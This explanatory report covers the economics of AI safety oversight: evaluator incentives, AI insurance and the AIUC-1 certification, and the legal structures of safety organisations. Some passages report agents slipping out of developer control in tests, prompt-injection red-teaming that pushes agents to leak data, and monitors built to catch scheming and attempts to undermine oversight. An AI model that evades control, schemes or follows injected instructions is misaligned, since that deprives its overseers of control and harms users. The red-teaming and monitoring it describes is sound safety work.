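Having a regulator assign the evaluator deals with the incentive more directly. The developer could still pay, but a harsh report would no longer reduce the evaluator's chance of being hired again, so the $2 million loss would disappear. The regulator would have to choose among the few organisations with the right skills, and it could choose badly or favour evaluators with political connections. Licensing, which Fathom proposes and the federal FRONTIER Act would introduce, is a weaker measure because a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed evaluator.

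Assigning evaluators to companies can also be hard to pass into law. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final financial reform act replaced the immediate requirement with a study, and regulators never set up the board, even though the rating agencies had just contributed to a global financial crisis. A similar proposal for AI might therefore fail even after a serious accident.

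A fixed term protects an evaluator while it works. A developer that had signed for three years couldn't end the contract after an embarrassing first report. But if the developer decided whether to renew, the evaluator would still have a reason to be lenient near the end of the term. A term that can't be renewed removes this reason, but the evaluator then has to leave just when it knows the developer's systems well. With only three or four qualified evaluators, each would also soon be due for another turn, which might still make it lenient.

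Transluce's position shows that a short engagement can put pressure on an evaluator even without a fee. Its pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, and it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access. The two have not settled the details, so OpenAI may be deciding how much access to give Transluce next time while Transluce writes its first report. OpenAI could have reduced this pressure, with little burden on itself, by committing to the second project before the first began.

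An evaluator funded by philanthropy doesn't need to charge the developer a fee, but the developer still controls access to its models. Losing that access could also reduce the evaluator's funding, because donors may be less willing to support an evaluator that no longer sees the most advanced models. Donors' budgets are also limited. The hypothetical continuous audits of eight developers described earlier would cost $120 million a year, more than the total commitments METR raised in six months. Donations are therefore better suited to investigating incidents and developing new tests than to supervising the whole industry for years.

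Publication rights address the risk that a developer withholds a harsh report. METR's terms at Anthropic are stronger than Transluce's at OpenAI, because Transluce can't report on internal models. But publication can increase the financial pressure on the evaluator. After a harsh private report, the developer only has to pay for repairs, while a public one may also drive away customers, which gives the developer more reason to choose a different evaluator next time. The right to publish therefore works best for an evaluator whose future work doesn't depend on the developer.

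None of these remedies checks whether the evaluator was right. In Gujarat, inspectors checked the auditors' work by measuring some of the plants again. A second AI evaluator could likewise repeat a random sample of tests, provided the developer kept a copy of the exact model and gave both evaluators access to it. Repeating a tenth of a $3 million audit might cost about $300,000. The check would be most reliable for tests with clear results, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer, and least reliable for judgements about a model's intentions.

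## Insurance and certification

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate tests. An insurer that offers a customer good terms because of a lenient test may have to pay for the failures the test missed, while an evaluator that runs a lenient test usually loses only some of its reputation.

Insurance for AI systems generally works in four steps. An insurer adopts a standard that lists the controls a customer needs, such as a block on unauthorised payments. An assessor tests the customer's AI system and examines the customer's procedures. The insurer uses the results to decide whether to offer cover, what to charge and what to exclude. If a covered failure happens, the insurer pays the customer's losses, or the compensation the customer owes to others, up to the policy limit.

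### How a safety control can pay for itself

An insurance premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + the insurer's costs + a margin for uncertainty

The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average cost. The insurer's costs include selling policies and handling claims. The margin covers bad years and the possibility that the insurer has misjudged the risk, so it tends to be large for a new technology.

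Suppose a company sells AI customer service agents to shops, and an insurer estimates a 4% chance each year of a failure that would cost $5 million. The company could halve that chance by having a person approve every large refund, which would cost $110,000 a year. A certificate showing that the control works would cost another $30,000.

| Yearly cost | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
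| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Insurer's costs | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Margin for uncertainty | $140,000 | $80,000 |
| Premium | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| Control and certificate | $0 | $140,000 |
| Total for the company | $400,000 | $380,000 |

The company ends up $20,000 better off. If it had no insurance and considered only average losses, it would refuse the control, which would cost $110,000 and save $100,000. The control is worth buying because the test reduces the insurer's uncertainty, which allows a smaller margin. But the insurer has to pass the saving on. If it cut the premium by only $120,000, the company would be better off without the control.

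Some evidence suggests that controls can shrink the largest losses, which strongly influence the margin. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) analysed 1,000 records of coding agents' work and found that controls adapted to each record cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The records aren't insurance claims, so the result doesn't show how much insurers would have saved.

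### The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

The best-known specialist is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly METR's chief operating officer. AIUC announced $15 million in seed funding in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) listed Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the investors. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reported another $40 million in September 2026. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* puts the total at about €47 million, which fits the two rounds' combined $55 million.

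AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard is presented as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a type of audit report on data security that business customers often demand from software suppliers.

A company that wants the certificate first fixes its weaknesses with AIUC's help, according to Schellman, the audit firm. AIUC then attacks the company's agent with prompt injections and tries to make it leak data or misuse its tools. AI runs about 5,000 tests and analyses the results, and people make the final check. Schellman or another accredited auditor, such as BSI, then examines the company's policies and records. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter, according to *Why You Should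 Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells insurance priced using that standard. AIUC also tests safeguards that it has helped its customers improve. Schellman's chief executive criticised a similar overlap when discussing the White House Accord. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, which makes its audit more independent but doesn't remove the conflict of interest from AIUC's tests.

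AIUC may not bear much of the loss from a bad certificate. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer but arranges policies for licensed insurers, and names Beazley as one of them. If so, the insurer would pay the claims unless AIUC had agreed to share them. AIUC would be hurt mainly if insurers stopped backing its policies.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, was the first company to put an AIUC-1-backed policy into effect, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The policy covers voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use, for example when an agent gives a caller incorrect information. The announcement refers only to "leading insurers" and gives no premium, limit or exclusions, so outsiders can't tell how much risk the insurers accepted. An anonymous wiki page, *AIUC-1*, also lists UiPath, which sells automation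 software, and Fin, a customer service agent, as certified.

### Munich Re's narrower promise

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold insurance called aiSure since 2018. It covers guarantees that AI vendors make to their customers. Suppose a vendor guarantees a bank that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If criminals change their methods and the software catches only 85%, the vendor owes the bank compensation, and Munich Re pays it up to a limit.

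In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 threats. They judged that AIUC publicly claims to cover 44 of the threats and aiSure 12. Because the policies are mostly confidential, they relied on marketing material and public filings, which don't establish that AIUC would pay in all 44 cases.

Munich Re's cover is easier to price because the bank can measure the software's accuracy every month. The premium rises with use, each guarantee has its own limit, and Munich Re can use regular reports to spot a growing problem before it leads to many claims. But a guarantee of average accuracy gives little protection against an agent that performs well for a year and then deletes a customer's records.

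### What ordinary policies now leave out

Many companies already have insurance that might unintentionally cover AI failures. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, an AIUC report found that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC benefits if that figure alarms people, and some in the industry think such warnings exaggerate the danger. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering an agent has no reason to ask for better controls.

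Some insurers are excluding AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced endorsements CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, which let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies cover injuries and property damage. Leung and colleagues found that the endorsements' public wording directly captures only three of their 55 threats, but they warn that insurers could interpret it much more broadly.

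W. R. Berkley went further in late 2025 with form PC 51380, an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. It applies to 39 of the 55 threats. AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial have also filed exclusions, though the full wording isn't always public. Some insurers of architects and engineers now exclude AI-generated specifications and drawings.

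Other insurers, such as CFC, have instead added explicit AI cover to several kinds of policy. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that exclusions create an opening for specialist insurers. A customer that loses its silent cover and doesn't replace it has to pay for failures itself, and if it can't, its victims may get nothing.

### Why liability creates the demand

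Much of this cover is liability insurance, which pays what a customer legally owes to others. A company that nobody can successfully sue has little reason to buy liability insurance, however much harm it causes. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, which gave other companies with chatbots a reason to consider cover. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in Google's AI search summaries. Dattani argues that legal liability has kept larger companies from using AI more widely (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, 2026).

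Liability also determines whose losses affect the premium. If the refund agent's failure cost strangers another $20 million that they couldn't recover in court, the insurer would charge nothing for that damage and offer no discount for preventing it, so the externality would remain.

The extent of AI developers' liability is still unclear, as California's suit against OpenAI illustrates. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community. The complaint also cites more than 80 cases in which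 OpenAI reported losing control of agents during tests.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also said it had strengthened its safeguards. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

An insurer would struggle to price California's case against OpenAI even if it knew the state would win. California wants up to $2,500 for each violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. The penalties could reach $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

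Insurance might not pay anyway. California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering penalties or restitution in unfair competition suits by the attorney general. Liability policies also commonly exclude harm that the customer expected or intended. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If a court agreed, an insurer could use that finding to dispute a claim. The suit is more likely to create demand for cover indirectly, if it encourages businesses to seek damages because the agents entered their systems.

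### Prices without a loss history

Car insurers can study millions of accidents, but AI insurers have very few claims to learn from. Suppose 100 certified companies go a year without a serious failure. At 95% confidence, the annual chance of one could still be as high as 3% per company. If a failure costs $5 million, the expected loss per company could be from almost nothing to $150,000 a year.

Leung and colleagues found no published loss history for any of the specialist AI products they examined. By mid-2026, AIUC and Armilla, another specialist, had been selling cover for less than two policy years. A companion study matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that aiSure insures against, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift rarely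 makes the news, so it may cause losses that public incident records miss, but insurers don't seem to base their coverage on how often a threat appears in those records.

Test results can only partly replace claims data. If 2% of simulated attacks succeed, the insurer still doesn't know how often real attackers will try or how much each success will cost. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers benchmark tests inadequate for insurers' needs, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Sharing claims data would help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the AIUC report behind the 90% figure, cites the example of the Closed Claims Project, which collected malpractice claims against American anaesthetists to find out what was harming patients. AI models change faster than anaesthesia,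 so old claims would become less useful sooner.

### When one model fails for everyone

Insurance works best when customers' losses have separate causes. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, its annual payout would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years.

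Now suppose all the customers use the same model, and a faulty update makes every agent fail at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If it collected $15 million a year in premiums, it would need about 67 years of premiums to cover that one loss.

Many agents run on models from a few companies. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that insurers have not modelled this shared exposure. Certifying each customer separately does little to reduce it, because 1,000 companies could pass the same tests and then receive the same faulty update. Customers could keep a second model as a backup, though the two models may share some weaknesses.

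Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers AI losses across an insurer's customers. Investors could take some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which lose value when a defined disaster happens. But there is no agreed definition of an AI disaster that would trigger payment. An outage is easy to observe, but a model can also cause large losses while running normally.

### Losses larger than the policy

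Leung and colleagues list liability cover of $50 million from AIUC and $25 million from Armilla. AIUC's report describes a hypothetical severe AI event with $100 billion in direct losses. A $50 million policy would cover 0.05% of those losses. If the developer also paid out $10 billion, its entire assets, about 90% of the losses would still be uncompensated.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. For biological attacks and loss of control, they suggest that developers insure one another through a jointly owned mutual, with catastrophe bonds or government support for the largest losses. Terrorism insurance is a precedent for government support. After the September 11 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to bear part of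 the cost.

### What the certificate rewards

AIUC-1 involves thousands of test attacks as well as a check of documents, but the balance between the two varies by risk. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the controls against catastrophic misuse call for a company to "implement or document" guardrails. If auditors take that wording literally, a company could satisfy them with a well-written description. CompliancePoint, which advises companies on certification, says a company with good AI governance may be able to qualify in five to ten weeks.

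For ordinary failures, insurers could correct a weak certification requirement over time. If certified companies leaked data as often as uncertified ones, insurers would stop giving discounts for the certificate or demand harder tests. This wouldn't work for catastrophic misuse, because decades could pass without a claim even if the guardrails were poor.

### Which harms insurance can price

Leung and colleagues consider a risk insurable when losses are random, measurable, mostly independent and limited in size, and when customers can afford the premium and don't cause losses deliberately. The table applies those conditions to the harms that matter most here.

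| Harm | Can private insurers price it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice to a single customer | Yes | Losses are frequent, separate and limited |
| Gradual loss of accuracy | Yes | Both sides can measure it |
| Data theft through prompt injection | Partly | The risk depends on how the customer sets up the agent |
| Deliberately false claims about AI | No | The customer controls whether they happen |
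| A fault in a widely shared model | Only up to small limits | Claims arrive together |
| A biological attack or loss of control | Only up to a fixed limit, with great uncertainty | There is no loss history, and the damage could exceed any policy |

Limiting what an AI agent can do may be a better response to data theft than insuring against it. An agent is especially vulnerable when it can read private data, receive material from strangers and send messages out. Removing one of these abilities prevents some thefts that a filter would miss, and an insurer could require this as a condition of cover.

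Insurers can price only the part of a catastrophic loss that they agree to pay. If a policy covers at most $1 billion, the insurer pays the same amount for a $1 billion accident as for a $100 billion one, so the premium gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the larger accident.

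## Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and their investors

Customers and insurers pay little to prevent the worst accidents, so organisations that try to prevent them usually do so by choice. Their legal form affects who makes that choice, who can overrule it and who pays for the work. Some nonprofits have recently become companies to grow faster, while others have raised tens of millions of dollars from donors without changing form.

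### Three legal forms

The table shows how the forms usually work in the United States.

| Question | Nonprofit | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation (PBC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Nobody | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Who can receive profits? | Nobody | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Who can enforce the mission? | The state's attorney general | Nobody, since it needs no mission | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
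| How does it raise money? | Donations, grants, loans and fees | Shares, loans and fees | Shares, loans, fees and sometimes grants |
| How does it pay staff? | Salaries | Salaries and shares | Salaries and shares |

A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it has to keep the surplus and use it for its mission. It can also sell services. Most hospitals and universities are nonprofits that get most of their income this way, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025).

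Offering shares helps a company hire. Suppose an engineer can earn $200,000 a year at a nonprofit, or $180,000 and 0.5% of a start-up. If the start-up sells for $190 million, about what Check Point paid for Lakera, her shares could bring her up to $950,000. If it fails, her shares are worthless and she has given up $20,000 a year in salary. The shares also give her a financial interest in keeping customers, even if her job is to decide whether a customer's model is dangerous.

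### Why a ban on paying out profits can earn trust

Lawyers call this ban the nondistribution constraint. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that it reassures people who can't judge the quality of what they are paying for, a problem he called contract failure.

Suppose someone pays $3 million for an audit of a frontier model and can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. A company could save $1 million by doing a superficial audit and pay the money to its shareholders. A nonprofit could save the same amount, but it would have to keep the money in the organisation. Its managers might still benefit, perhaps by spending it on a nicer office or a favourite research project, but they would gain less than shareholders would. On Hansmann's theory, a buyer who understands this has a reason to prefer the nonprofit.

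*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes the theory. It concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit companies, and that comparing what their managers gain from cheating is the wrong way to judge this. One reason for doubt is that a nonprofit's manager may have less to lose from cheating as well as less to gain. For example, if a nonprofit's reputation suffers, no shareholder loses money and demands a new manager.

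*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure explains donors' behaviour better than customers'. A developer that buys a list of successful attacks from an AI evaluator can check the list by trying the attacks, but a donor who pays for an investigation of the same developer can't repeat the work, and neither can members of the public who read the report. Hansmann's argument therefore supports METR's donor-funded investigations more strongly than red-teaming that a developer commissions for itself. A nonprofit that charges developers faces the same pressure from paying clients as a company does.

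### Directors' duties in Delaware

Luthien, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are all Delaware PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit in the company's charter and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise long-term value for shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that they may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end.

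The difference is clearest when a company is for sale. Suppose a developer offers $400 million for an evaluator and plans to end the evaluator's public reports, while a security company offers $300 million and promises to continue them. The directors of an ordinary company that had decided to sell would have to seek the best price, which would favor the developer. A PBC's directors could choose the security company, or they could choose the developer as long as they had considered the public benefit.

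Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed on 29 July 2026 that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to put the best price ahead of everything else. It was the court's first written decision on the duties of such directors. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student loan company that was running short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors accepted financing that would let two existing lenders increase their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched properly for a better deal, and the court dismissed the case.

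The court relied on a section of the statute that protects well-informed directors with no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that this should give boards "significant protection and flexibility". The shareholders had complained only about money, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a board neglects its public benefit.

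Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no legal duty to the people its mission is meant to help, and only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit and mission. At a private company worth $1.25 billion, Goodfire's valuation in February 2026, those shareholders would need $25 million of shares.

The threshold is lower at a large listed company, where $2 million of shares is enough. Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026 at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, so shareholders who together own about 0.0001% of the company could sue. They would still have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, were badly informed or had made an indefensible decision. People who own no shares can't sue this way, even if the company's model has harmed them.

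The statute also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets its own objectives and measures. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have anyone check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. The statute sets no special voting threshold for removing the public benefit from the charter, so shareholders can apparently do so with the same vote as for other changes.

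### How Apollo Research became a company

Apollo Research spent its first two and a half years under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and does administrative work for a newer project. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Apollo also earned some income from governments and developers.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) shows how hard it was to grow this way. Apollo typically had enough money to last nine months. It was looking for donors who would regularly give at least $1 million, and it said its salaries were uncompetitive. Fundraising took up so much of the leaders' time that their technical work and management suffered.

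On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

The new company needed research and software that the nonprofit owned. If the company had received them free, its shareholders would have gained charitable assets, which the nondistribution constraint exists to prevent. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company paid the nonprofit that amount. The nonprofit's future is not settled, but it intends to spend its remaining money on its original mission, for example by supporting the field of evaluations.

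Early research is hard to value because its worth depends on products that nobody has built yet. Apollo's announcement doesn't give the price or mention any shares for the nonprofit. If the nonprofit has no shares and the company sells for $500 million in a few years, the nonprofit would receive none of that money, even if the 2026 valuation was fair.

The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The company reported that investors offered more money than it accepted, but did not publish the amount or the valuation.

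To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress. The board had three seats when Apollo announced the change, so the other two directors could outvote him. The mission directors' share of the votes would fall to a fifth if the board grew to five seats, and return to a third at six.

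Apollo has not announced a veto for mission directors or said who can remove them. If ordinary shareholders can remove them, the seats will last only as long as shareholders want them. But a mission director would hear about a bad plan early and could resign in protest. If Kokotajlo resigned publicly, he would embarrass Apollo, which chose him for his concern about AI risk.

### A product arm beside a research group

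Apollo continued its research and set up a separate team for products. The team's first product, Watcher, monitors coding agents. Apollo and Tailscale, a networking company, introduced it in February 2026 (Apollo Research, *Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026).

Like the monitor in the refund example, Watcher scores each action before the agent takes it and keeps a record. It lets the agent read files and make ordinary edits, but blocks actions such as leaking a password or publishing private code. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the company tuned the software using tens of thousands of records of real agents' work and more than 40 types of failure. These figures don't show how many dangerous actions Watcher misses.

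Apollo offers Watcher free to anyone who signs up and invites teams to get in touch if they want to run it on their own servers. The number of users would therefore be a poor guide to revenue. A free version can attract paying customers later, as Promptfoo's did.

Watcher deals with some of the problems that Apollo studied as a nonprofit. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* lists Watcher's targets as including deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and ordinary security failures. Most monitors for deployers concentrate on the ordinary failures, so Watcher may be more relevant to severe risks if it can reliably detect the first two.

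Philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance work and part of its research, which can be hard to separate from its product work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to Apollo for building monitors that detect when frontier agents are scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims. Better monitors would also improve Apollo's Watcher product. Before giving Apollo another grant, donors have to ask whether its investors would have paid for the same work, even if they might be pleased to see the research reach thousands of users.

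### Luthien's conversion and FAR.AI's grants

Luthien, which develops safety software for coding agents, announced its change to a PBC soon after Apollo did. Luthien gave speed as a main reason. It thought grants came too slowly for a market in which companies were rapidly adopting coding agents, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. It had also joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up programme that accepts only for-profit organisations.

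Luthien's move from a nonprofit to a company was simpler than Apollo's. Its founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company, so the company had nothing to buy from the nonprofit. They discussed the remaining grant money with each donor separately.

Luthien's charter allows a separate body to elect a mission director, but the company has postponed the appointment and set no deadline. For now it relies on its founders, who have signed pledges to the mission and whose shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote each, the founders will hold a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the shares.

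This gives Luthien's founders more power to resist investors than Apollo's mission director has. But it protects the mission only while they support it. A founder who ran out of money or received a very attractive offer could use the same votes to change direction.

FAR.AI remained a nonprofit and secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The donors include Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a team that connects technical research with policy, support at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. Few customers would pay to train researchers who may later work elsewhere.

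The total is larger than the early funding rounds of several safety start-ups, including White Circle's $11 million and Disseqt AI's $8 million, and METR has since raised even more from donors. Some donors will therefore fund nonprofits on a substantial scale, which weakens the argument that a safety organisation has to become a company to grow, though it doesn't help organisations those donors turn down. Because a handful of large funders make many of the funding decisions, a nonprofit may choose its projects to suit their preferences.

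Donations also run out. At $500,000 a year each, the figure assumed earlier for an audit specialist, 30 researchers would use up $30 million in two years, leaving nothing for fellows or workshops. FAR.AI could cover part of the cost with contracts such as its work for the EU's AI Office, but it would have to raise the rest from donors again.

FAR.AI believes that having varied funders protects its independence. The Frontier Model Forum supports one of them, the AI Safety Fund, so part of FAR.AI's money is connected to the developers whose safety practices it wants to influence. FAR.AI has several other donors and could probably afford to lose that grant.

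### Why venture investors need a few very large successes

A company can raise money without applying for grants, but a venture fund will invest only if the company might become extremely valuable. Most start-ups return little, so a fund's performance depends on its one or two best investments.

Suppose a fund has $100 million and hopes to triple it over ten years. It buys 10% of each of 20 companies, paying $5 million per stake. The table shows one way for it to reach $300 million, ignoring fees.

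| Number of companies | Sale price of each | The fund's total share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Nothing | $0 |
| 5 | $50 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $250 million | $50 million |
| 1 | $2.25 billion | $225 million |

Without the most successful company, the fund would get back $75 million and lose a quarter of its money. Early investors' stakes usually shrink when a company sells more shares. If the fund's stake fell from 10% to 6%, the best company would have to sell for $3.75 billion to bring in the same $225 million. The fund doesn't know in advance which company will succeed, so it wants each of them to have a chance of becoming worth that much.

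Suppose a safety consultancy has 40 employees and makes $2 million in profit a year. Its owners could live well on that for decades. If a buyer paid ten times its yearly profit, the consultancy would sell for $20 million and the fund would receive $2 million, less than half of what it had invested. To sell for $2.25 billion at the same multiple, the consultancy would need a profit of $225 million a year, which would take 4,500 employees at the same profit per employee.

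The fund would do better to back a start-up with a 5% chance of selling for $3 billion. The start-up's average outcome would be $150 million, even though it would fail 19 times out of 20. The consultancy would have to fund its growth with customers' fees, a bank loan or money from investors willing to accept a share of its profits.

The highest reported price in past acquisitions of guardrail and agent-testing companies was perhaps $700 million, for Protect AI. A 10% stake would have returned $70 million, an excellent result for one investment but far short of the $225 million this fund needs. OpenAI was reportedly interested in buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and a sale at that price would have returned enough.

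By the same calculation, a venture-backed evaluator has reason to seek customers other than frontier developers. Under the earlier middle estimate, ten developers would spend only $150 million a year on all evaluators combined. Software that any company with coding agents can install has a much larger possible market. Apollo raised its seed round to develop products, and its investors would have found it harder to justify paying for evaluations alone.

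### Investors who share the mission

Some investors want to reduce the risks from AI as well as make money. Juniper Ventures backs AI safety start-ups, and Macroscopic Ventures makes grants as well as investments. The Safe AI Fund (SAIF) is an early-stage fund started by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator. Catalyze Impact, an incubator, works at an earlier stage, helping people found AI safety organisations. Unlike Seldon Lab, it works with nonprofits as well as companies.

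Such investors can be useful even on ordinary terms, because they may understand a technical idea that other investors dismiss, or care whether a product reduces severe risks. They could also offer better terms. A fund might wait 20 years for its money, accept a limit on its returns or promise not to push for a sale that would end the company's safety research.

There is little public evidence that safety-focused investors set different terms from other investors. Investors in the same round usually buy the same kind of shares, so Juniper, Macroscopic and SAIF probably invested in Apollo on much the same terms as 50Y. The mission seats are the only unusual condition Apollo has announced, and the other investors accepted them too. Seldon Lab's best-documented condition is that its participants be for-profit, which made Luthien adopt a more conventional structure.

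How freely a fund can offer better terms depends on where its money comes from. If its backers expect to triple their investment, it needs a $2.25 billion success as much as any other fund does. An investor that uses charitable money could treat a safer world as part of its return, so it might be happy to own part of the $2 million consultancy.

Becoming a PBC doesn't seem to deter early investors. Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products*, which accompanied Apollo's announcement, defines these as products that make advanced AI meaningfully safer and also earn a profit. In a reply, a member of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, wrote that no investor had appeared to care about its PBC status when it raised seed money, and thought the same was true of a third start-up, Theorem Labs. Two companies are a very small sample. Investors may not mind PBC status because it leaves directors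 free to put returns first.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI once put an unusual cap on its investors' returns. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*, investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit's mission. Someone who invested $10 million, for example, could receive up to $1 billion. The cap would have limited returns only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which is also when investors had the most to gain from removing it.

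OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressured the company, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but OpenAI could hardly operate without its staff and investors.

OpenAI next removed its cap on profits. In late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a more traditional structure without limits on profits, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Former employees and other experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's first restructuring plan. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter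 #53*, they argued that the existing structure put the mission ahead of profit and let the attorneys general enforce it on the public's behalf. They objected that the plan would take control away from the nonprofit and create a PBC that only had to balance the mission against profit.

OpenAI changed the plan and reached an agreement with both attorneys general in October 2025. The business became a PBC and dropped the profit cap, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general who oversee nonprofits can therefore have some influence on a very large company, even if they don't preserve every safeguard.

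OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. A weaker statement gives anyone who wants to enforce the mission less to rely on, even if the company's conduct stays the same.

The foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. That is about $1 in grants for every $4,000 it held. Shares are harder to spend than cash, and the restructuring came late in the year, so later grants may be much larger. A nonprofit with most of its wealth in OpenAI has a financial reason to favour the company's growth over restraint.

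Anthropic tried to build its safeguards into its shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect and remove a majority of its directors. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it could replace directors who refused to do so.

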